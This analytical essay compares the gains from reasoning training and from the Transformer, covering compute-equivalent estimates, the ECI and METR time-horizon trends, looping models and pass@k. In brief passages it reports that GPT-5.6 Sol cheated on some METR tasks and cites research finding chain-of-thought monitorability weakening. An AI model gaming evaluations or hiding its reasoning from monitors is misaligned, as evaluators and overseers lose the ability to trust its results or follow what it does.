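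Several of the questions have the same chemical element as their answer but require progressively more steps to reach it. When the question named Belgrade as one of the links, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. Subramani estimates that Astra can follow four or five links without writing out the steps, compared with two or three for Sol.

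He suspects looping, because repeated passes give the network several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. That would fit the results well, but Astra also differs from Sol in its training, and the test cannot separate the effects of looping and training. A stronger base model could explain much of the gap. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls, meaning that they predict text better.

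OpenAI's November research on the same question, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" both improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in one. Pachocki is a co-author, and the first finding qualifies his September statement because it includes architecture among the causes. However, the summary doesn't mention looping or attribute any share of Astra's improvement to it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports from the institute's own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

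To isolate the effect of looping, researchers would need to train two models, one looped and one not, with the same data and computation, and test both without written reasoning. The experiments on text prediction come close to this design but measure something else. Outsiders can also vary the number of passes in open models such as Inkling 2 Mini, but this is a weaker test, since a model trained for three passes may do badly with one simply because it wasn't trained that way.

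### A new demand and a small change

The idea of looping predates reasoning training. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, five years after the Universal Transformer came out. There are also reasons to loop that are unrelated to long reasoning. Nanbeige's makers wanted more capacity without more weights, and a smaller model is cheaper to store and serve.

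Reasoning training did make looping more valuable, because anything that shortens a long chain of thought saves money. The looped network in the table does twice as much computation per token as the ordinary 8-layer one, so it breaks even if it writes half as many tokens. A model that writes only a short answer has far fewer tokens to cut. Thinking Machines Lab says looping lets Inkling 2 Mini reach the right answer with fewer tokens, especially in long coding tasks. This supports Rohan Anil's complaint that written reasoning is an expensive way to add depth. The motive for Astra is less clear, because the reports mention efficiency in general, and Astra is still a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards.

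Looping changes the order of operations, so unlike reasoning training, it is a change in architecture. But with a small, fixed number of passes, it hardly makes a new kind of network. In principle, an engineer could stack two copies of Nanbeige's 22 layers and run the result as an ordinary 44-layer Transformer. Attention and the feed-forward networks would work exactly as before. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak", which seems fair for two or three passes.

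People who believe that the real change in architecture is under way can therefore point to a change in the network's structure, but so far it is much smaller than the replacement of recurrence with attention. Their case would be far stronger if a large language model could set the number of passes for each problem and keep improving over hundreds of passes. Such a model could no longer be copied into an ordinary network of fixed depth, and the result about logarithmic depth would begin to apply to it.

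## The gain from reasoning training measured against the gain from the Transformer

Looping with only two or three passes changes the network's architecture but saves a modest amount of computation. Reasoning training may save far more without changing the architecture, which is why Epoch AI remarked that it was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer. Epoch AI estimates the gain from reasoning training at around 10x, while estimates of the gain from the Transformer range from about 7x to more than 300x.

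### Turning a score into an amount of compute

Both numbers are compute-equivalent gains. If *C*_new is the training compute a new method uses and *C*_old is what the older method would need to match it, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

Epoch AI had to estimate *C*_old from a curve because nobody has trained a copy of GPT-4o with ten times the compute. It plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. It then used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to reach o1's score, and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the total training compute, which is too little to matter here.

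o1's gain over GPT-4o was roughly 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems, for other OpenAI reasoning models, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1x, meaning no gain, to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

The method needs a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from, and companies don't always identify the ordinary one. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch AI paired the two Claude models because Anthropic described the newer one, with its extended thinking turned off, as an upgraded version of the older one. Any other upgrade Anthropic made would count as a gain from reasoning.

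DeepSeek named R1's base model, but comparing the two doesn't help much either. Too few DeepSeek models have suitable data to fit a good curve, and DeepSeek trained V3, the ordinary assistant, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit that the comparison is supposed to measure.

### How the slope of the curve changes the answer

The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line if each score *p* is converted to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1. Suppose that ten times the training compute adds *b* units of log-odds for ordinary models, and that reasoning training adds Δ units. Then

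$$\text{gain}=10^{\Delta/b}$$

For a reasoning model that raises the score from 50% to 73%, Δ is 1, and the gain depends entirely on *b*:

| Log-odds added by ten times the compute | Gain from raising the score to 73% |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 3x |
| 1 | 10x |
| 0.79 | About 18x |
| 0.5 | 100x |

The same 23-point gain can therefore be equivalent to a 3x or a 100x increase in pre-training compute, depending on the benchmark. The gain from reasoning training looks enormous on a benchmark where extra pre-training helps little, which partly explains why Epoch AI's range is so wide.

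Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the slope of 0.79 from 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They adjusted for each model's developer and release period, so the slope isolates the effect of compute better than a curve drawn through one company's releases.

Epoch AI did not make such an adjustment, which probably lowers its estimates. OpenAI's later models had more compute than its earlier ones, but they also had better data and methods, and fitting a simple curve attributes all of the improvement to compute. Suppose the true slope is 0.79, but developers made each unit of compute three times as effective while increasing compute tenfold. The fitted slope would then be about 1.17, and the gain in the example would be estimated at 7x instead of 18x.

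The neglected progress was substantial. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective on MMLU-Pro between their first period, which began in late 2022, and their last, which ended in early 2025. They estimate an 11-fold gain on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, one of the tests Epoch AI used.

Differences between individual models are a larger source of error. Even after allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On the hardest MATH problems, the ratio was 186, so a tenfold difference between two arbitrary models would be unremarkable. Comparing a reasoning model with its own base model removes much of this variation, so it matters a lot that Epoch AI had to guess some of the pairs.

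The method also becomes unreliable near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 53% counts as a 1.3x gain, while going from 95% to 98% counts as almost 9x. When the gain is very large, *C*_old may correspond to a training run that is impossible because there isn't enough text.

### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, using the same weights, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of more test-time compute. It measured the first by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and the second by turning extended thinking on. The two contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, a 10x gain split evenly is about 3.2x from each.

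This division probably attributes too much of the gain to training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the first 3.2x also came from longer answers. Extended thinking then multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. But training makes the extra tokens useful, so any division between training and longer output is somewhat arbitrary.

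The extra tokens matter more when comparing total compute, because a compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. To estimate roughly how much difference this makes, let one unit be the compute needed to train the ordinary model, and let *q* be the compute it would use to answer all its users' questions.

A company could match the reasoning model by training with 10 units. The usual practice since 2022 is to increase the model's size and its training data equally, so the new model would be √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large and cost 3.2 times as much per token. Alternatively, the company could spend 1.2 units on training a reasoning model whose answers are 15 times as long. The totals are

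$$\text{larger model: } 10+3.2q,\qquad \text{reasoning model: } 1.2+15q$$

The two totals are equal when *q* is about 0.75. A laboratory that wants to solve a few hard problems, with *q* = 0.1, uses 2.7 units with the reasoning model and 10.3 with the larger one. A company that devotes as much to answering questions as to training, with *q* = 1, uses 16.2 with the reasoning model and 13.2 with the larger one.

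These figures leave out the extra computation that attention needs for long texts, and including it would favour the larger model. They also assume that every question gets a long answer, though a company can save long answers for hard questions. So the tenfold saving holds for difficult work done in small quantities, but it can disappear when a model answers millions of routine questions at length.

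### Which benchmarks improved

The gain also varied between subjects. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the American maths exam, as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on each benchmark. Reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher on most benchmarks, excluding the tenth or so that showed no real gain.

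The weak results included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that fiction provides a poor training signal because it is hard to grade automatically, and that locating a photograph may depend more on visual perception than on reasoning.

Neither explanation fits every case. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also involves images. On AidanBench, which tests creative open-ended answers, o1 and the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

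This is good evidence that the benefit went well beyond mathematics. It doesn't show that the benefit was tenfold everywhere, since Epoch AI calculated compute-equivalent gains on only a few benchmarks. A five-point improvement could represent a large gain or a trivial one, depending on the starting score and how steeply scores rise with compute.

### How much compute the Transformer saved

The earliest estimates come from translation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation from the training compute reported in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and the best earlier system in their comparison took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of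 23. For the larger Transformer, the figures were 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. They gave a range of 20x to 50x.

Both estimates may be somewhat high. The 2014 system was three years old when the Transformer appeared, and researchers had made other improvements in between. The earlier system in the second ratio was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained networks and so takes several times as much computation to train as a single network.

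For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 103 Transformers and 127 other language models, mostly recurrent ones, and fitted an equation relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and year. The equation included an extra factor for Transformers, which lowered the error by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much training compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

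The interval is wide because the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways. Ho and colleagues warn that their data can't give reliable estimates for specific innovations, and that experiments would give better ones.

#### Training both networks side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments. They trained LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, and modern Transformers on the same web text. The models were tiny, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, separately for each design. They then measured how far each model's prediction error, or loss, was above 1.9, their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. For training compute *C*, the excess loss followed these curves:

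$$L_{\text{Transformer}}=86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The larger exponent means that the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. To find the gain, suppose an LSTM trained with compute *C* has the same loss as a Transformer trained with a smaller amount *C*′. Setting the two expressions equal shows that *C*′ grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.72. The gain is *C*/*C*′, so

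$$\text{gain}\propto C^{\,1-0.72}=C^{\,0.28}$$

The Transformer has no single compute-equivalent gain, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9 (10^0.28).

This explains why the paper's figures differ so much. At an excess loss of 3.4, which even small models can reach, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At 2.5, it needed 29 times less. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives about 77 times less. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get 352 times less, even though they calculate that figure for an early style of Transformer trained with a less efficient balance of model size and data.

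The first two figures are measurements, and the last two are extrapolations. The 2023 figure assumes that curves fitted to tiny models hold for training runs more than a thousand times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) criticized an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The result is also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. The paper estimates that the Transformer and later improvements together saved 3,360x by 2023. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x.

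LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues expect Transformers to have a larger advantage on long passages, so the true gap could be wider.

The finding that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do is better supported than any of the extrapolated numbers. It appears within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, and an earlier study of speech models found the same. At 2017 compute, the extrapolation is also reasonably close to the translation results, which came from networks of about that scale.

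### Whether reasoning training saved more

Epoch AI didn't say which estimate of the Transformer's gain it meant. It was most likely the 7.2x estimate by Ho and colleagues, because Anson Ho was a lead author of that study and co-wrote the article on reasoning models. Compared with 7.2x, a gain of 10x is "plausibly larger", but the uncertainty in both figures is far greater than the difference between them. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, the article's slightly more modest subtitle calls reasoning models "as big of an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks".

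Other estimates of the Transformer's gain change the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 77x for 2017 compute, and credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60x. The 60x seems to be a misreading, since the only similar number in that study is the 61x for translation, which it quotes from Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues' 7.2x also depends on the assumption that Transformers and older networks have the same exponents, which the experiments contradict. Because of this assumption, their equation could not show an advantage that grows substantially with scale. It gives 6.6x at 10²² operations and 7.2x at 10²⁵.

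The estimates for the two innovations also measure different things:

| | Reasoning training | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measured by | Scores on science and maths questions | Mostly error in predicting text |
| Compute spent on each answer | Often 10 times as much or more | Not increased by writing longer answers |
| Source of the estimate | Pairs of released models | Past results and small experiments |
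| Scale | Leading models of 2024 and 2025 | From tiny models to projections for large ones |

The choice of performance measure could reverse the ranking. Reasoning training doesn't aim to improve the prediction of ordinary text, so its gain on that measure might be close to 1x or below. The Transformer's gain on the science questions in GPQA Diamond hasn't been measured, because nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to test on them. If LSTMs stopped improving before they reached GPT-4o's score, no amount of compute would let them match it, and the Transformer's gain would be undefined.

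Translation is the closest to a fair comparison, because BLEU, like GPQA Diamond, measures performance on a task. The translation estimates of 20x to 61x are all higher than Epoch AI's central figure for reasoning. They are probably too high, for the reasons above, but even if halved they would be at least 10x. About half of the reasoning gain also came from much longer answers, whereas the Transformer improved BLEU without longer translations. The Transformer therefore probably saved more training compute than reasoning training did.

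Counting operations also leaves out the Transformer's speed advantage, because the count doesn't include the time a chip sits idle while training a recurrent network. Ho and colleagues note that their figure may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute. That benefit would be considerable, since the training compute of the top-scoring models in Mertens and colleagues' data grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years. Reasoning training deserves some similar credit, because it gave developers two new productive uses for compute, reinforcement learning and longer answers.

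*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists long reasoning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", together with training on human ratings and the ability to handle images. Handling images, for example, lets a model do new tasks rather than the same tasks with less compute. This objection to measuring reasoning models by efficiency is strongest for problems that no realistic amount of pre-training would solve, and weaker for benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, on which ordinary models were improving steadily and might have reached o1's score a little later.

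### Whether the reasoning gain also grows with scale

Epoch AI made its estimate from some of the first reasoning models. If the gain grows with compute, as the Transformer's does, 10x could understate the gain at higher compute, as a 2017 measurement of the Transformer would have. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) calls reinforcement learning on chains of thought probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of recent years, but reports that no research yet shows how the gain changes with compute.

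There are reasons to expect the gain from reasoning training to grow with model size. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, which may be why it failed on DeepSeek's smaller general-purpose models. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. According to Forethought, several studies find that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

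*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides some experimental support. It pre-trained models of ten sizes on records of human games, varying the compute by a factor of 1,000, and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. Some models saw only the correct moves, while others also saw written reasoning. Both kinds of fine-tuning helped, but larger models were more likely to get at least one of 16 answers right if they had seen the reasoning, especially on hard puzzles. Models with more pre-training also did better after fine-tuning, which gave them a stronger starting point for reinforcement learning. The most compute used was only 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about the scale of the 2017 translation systems, so these results are weak evidence of the size of the gain in today's models.

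A direct measurement would be difficult. Researchers would have to apply the same reasoning training to a series of base models that differed only in compute, and the best amount of reinforcement learning might change with scale. Forethought adds that much of the value of reinforcement learning probably lies in how well it carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and that there is no agreed way to measure this. Outsiders also lack the data, because companies publish little about how much compute they use after pre-training.

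Perhaps for these reasons, no newer estimate has replaced the 10x figure. Epoch AI still used it in February 2026, and its list of research through September contains no newer one. Gundlach and colleagues mention it in an autumn 2026 revision of their paper, but they place reasoning outside the scope of their study and note that the gains come with much higher costs per answer. Models have changed a great deal since o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is a much better guide to what reasoning models added when they arrived than to what they add now.

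### Rivals since 2017

Reasoning training only has to beat the changes that came after the Transformer, not the Transformer itself, to be the largest change since. It does well against most later changes to the Transformer's design. Gundlach and colleagues removed four of these improvements from a modern Transformer, including a better way of representing word positions and a new activation function (the simple operation inside each feed-forward network). The separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33x.

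The same researchers calculated that a better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted after 2022, gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 2x to 4x.

Mixture of experts is a stronger candidate, and it is a change in architecture. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2x gain from earlier research, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate about 7x. Forethought cites two further studies, one giving 7x at 10²² operations and the other 20x at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with scale, but they disagree about its size. If the highest estimate is right, mixture of experts saved more training compute than reasoning training did, while also keeping the compute per token low.

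Better data may be another rival to reasoning training. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared the model designs and datasets of 2019 with those of recent years. They say that, read naively, their result means most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from collecting and filtering text more skilfully. But many teams did this work over several years, so it is hard to call it a single innovation.

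In 2023, before any reasoning model existed, Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain and found that individual methods applied after pre-training usually produced gains of 5x to 30x. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of these gains are comparable to its 10x figure for reasoning training. It ranks reasoning training higher because most of the earlier methods helped with only a narrow set of tasks, while reasoning training improved results on nearly every benchmark Epoch examined. The case for reasoning training as the largest advance since 2017 therefore depends more on the breadth of its gains than on their size.

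## Whether AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

The size of a compute-equivalent gain doesn't show whether AI progress sped up. The best available data suggest that it did, starting in 2024, and that the faster pace has lasted. Showing that reasoning training caused the speedup is harder, partly because one estimate puts the change five months before OpenAI released o1.

### Two measures of progress

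Single benchmarks are poor guides to the long-run pace, because models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, about 50 by mid-2026, into one scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the formula. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. The expected score is

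$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

If α is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Because the benchmarks overlap, it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

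METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It pays professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

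A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

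### How much faster

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in ECI scores for 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. The same method applied to METR's series gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

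Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures and checked which best predicted the later results. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and a coding test called WeirdML V2. Progress sped up on the first three. The best fit for those was two separate lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

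WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. The results also covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Epoch AI updated the separate ECI trend lines for reasoning models and other models with data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year for almost two years, compared with 6 points a year for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their fitted line was 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

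METR's own figures also show faster growth in recent years, but the amount depends on the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January and compared the doubling times:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

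These doubling times are fairly robust to errors in the measurements of how long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and guessed completion times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

### The latest readings

In the September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI score, 162.5, of any model released by mid-August. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then set a new record, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*.

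The time horizon has become hard to measure because models can now do nearly all the tasks. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success.

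*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR released on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

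### Why the bend comes before o1

The estimated bend in the ECI falls in April 2024, and its 90% interval ends on 19 August, before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September. This is not strong evidence against reasoning training as the cause, because the method tends to date a sudden jump too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so the steeper one has to start before the jump to reach the higher level. If the separate lines for reasoning and other models are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bend in April is therefore compatible with no real change until September.

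One score may also have the wrong date. The data behind the April estimate include only one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. In the newer data, the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7. If the high score belonged to the September version, dating it to May would have made the estimated bend earlier.

The separate trend lines are the main argument against attributing the speedup to a general improvement in AI development. Better data or larger budgets should have helped ordinary models too, but they improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the reasoning models' 14. However, progress in ordinary models also sped up during this period. The best ordinary model improved by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months, up to GPT-4.5. That later rate is about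 11 points a year, which is closer to the reasoning models' rate than to the ordinary models' overall rate.

Measurement error may explain some of the slow progress in the first year, since GPT-4's score could be off by several points. Later ordinary models may also have benefited indirectly from reasoning training, as DeepSeek-V3 did by learning from an early R1. But in METR's original series, an ordinary model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 30 minutes, between 22 for o1-preview and 39 for the full o1 in December. Something other than long chains of thought was probably speeding up progress in 2024.

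The evidence for the jump is better. DeepSeek released V3 and its reasoning model, R1, less than a month apart and built them on the same base model. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, about a year of progress at the ordinary models' rate, and had a horizon of 27 minutes, compared with 18 for V3. Differences in budget and pre-training data cannot explain much of that gap. The comparison does not explain why later reasoning models kept improving so quickly, but a plausible reason is that developers repeatedly increased the amount of reinforcement learning.

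### Other changes at the same time

Competition increased in early 2024. GPT-4 had held the ECI record for almost a year when Anthropic took it in February. OpenAI regained it in April, and Anthropic took it again in June, all before o1 was released. Competing companies may have released models sooner, which would make recorded progress speed up more than the underlying research did. Epoch AI checked whether release frequency affected its results by filling in the gaps between records, and its conclusions held.

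Spending also rose, but larger training runs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that GPT-5 took about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, and it scored 24 points higher. Spending on staff, experiments and running models could also have contributed. Patel and Han's results suggest that better data could have helped too.

Tool use is especially hard to separate from reasoning training, because developers often teach both with the same reinforcement learning. METR's agents can run code, see what went wrong and try again, so a model that is better at using tools will have a longer time horizon. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, which is consistent with tools having contributed a good deal. If reasoning training simply sped up progress on tasks whose answers a program can check, progress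 on WeirdML V2 should have accelerated too. Epoch AI itself says that more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another.

The steep line since late 2025 may partly reflect AI systems doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI systems were speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, and AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. If the finding is right, reasoning training contributed to this part of the speedup only indirectly,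 by helping to make the automated researchers capable enough.

### Whether the measurements created the bend

A rate of 14 points a year is faster than 6 only if a point represents the same amount of improvement at 150 as at 130. Lewis argues that nothing guarantees this. The formula assumes that going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 50% to 73%, and that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models, so the ranking of models is much more certain than the size of the gaps.

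Researchers also design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis finds that these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Adding them may have given more weight in the index to the skills developers were training at the time, making steady progress look like an acceleration.

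METR's series might have a similar flaw. It combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and the trend bends near the point where models had mastered the short tasks. If so, both series would be distorted in the same way, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. Lewis considers this explanation far from conclusive, but it also fits the lack of a bend in WeirdML V2, which is a single benchmark.

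*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each METR task is for AI. It finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's original series, the record time horizon rose from about 5 minutes in early 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, almost entirely within this range. The growth in 2024 therefore probably looks more impressive than it was. But horizons kept growing quickly above 30 minutes, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about twelve hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

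The separate trend lines cannot settle Lewis's objection, because tests that favour reasoning would also widen the gap between the lines. A better check would test all the models on the same varied tasks, chosen before reasoning models existed and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Epoch AI wants to add more benchmarks from outside maths and programming, but few of those have results for a long enough run of models.

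### The same test for the Transformer

To find out whether the Transformer changed the pace of progress, researchers would need to score several record-setting models from before 2017 and several from after it on the same tasks. The tasks would have to be easy enough for the older networks to solve some of them and hard enough that the newer ones did not solve them all. To draw separate trend lines for recurrent networks and Transformers, researchers would also need models of both kinds that developers were improving during the same years.

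The data from 2017 to 2020 are not enough to determine whether AI progress sped up when the Transformer arrived. When Epoch AI tried to extend the ECI backwards, it found only two usable points for 2019 and 2020, so it started the analysis in December 2021. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, at about two seconds, followed by GPT-3 at nine seconds. Both models are Transformers, so the series has no pre-Transformer trend to compare them with.

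The language models that Ho and colleagues used to estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain include both designs. Someone could look for a change in the pace of progress among them, but it would be measured in text-prediction error, which can't be converted into ECI points or hours of work. The date of any change would also be hard to interpret, because GPT-3 came three years after the Transformer and owed much of its ability to a far larger training run.

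## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Faster progress on benchmarks may reflect greater reliability rather than new abilities, so the fifth test depends on what the base model can do given many attempts. If it can already find the answers that way, reasoning training mainly makes existing ability usable, and pre-training deserves much of the credit.

### Counting success over many attempts

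Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a test. After reasoning training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

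| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

With one attempt, the trained model is 40 times better. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly everything, while the trained model no longer solves a fifth of the problems. The first row matters to someone who wants an answer to a question, but the last row is better evidence of whether training added any abilities.

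In practice, researchers don't know *p*. They sample *n* answers to each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of *k* answers would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if 3 of 256 answers are right, pass@64 is about 58%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

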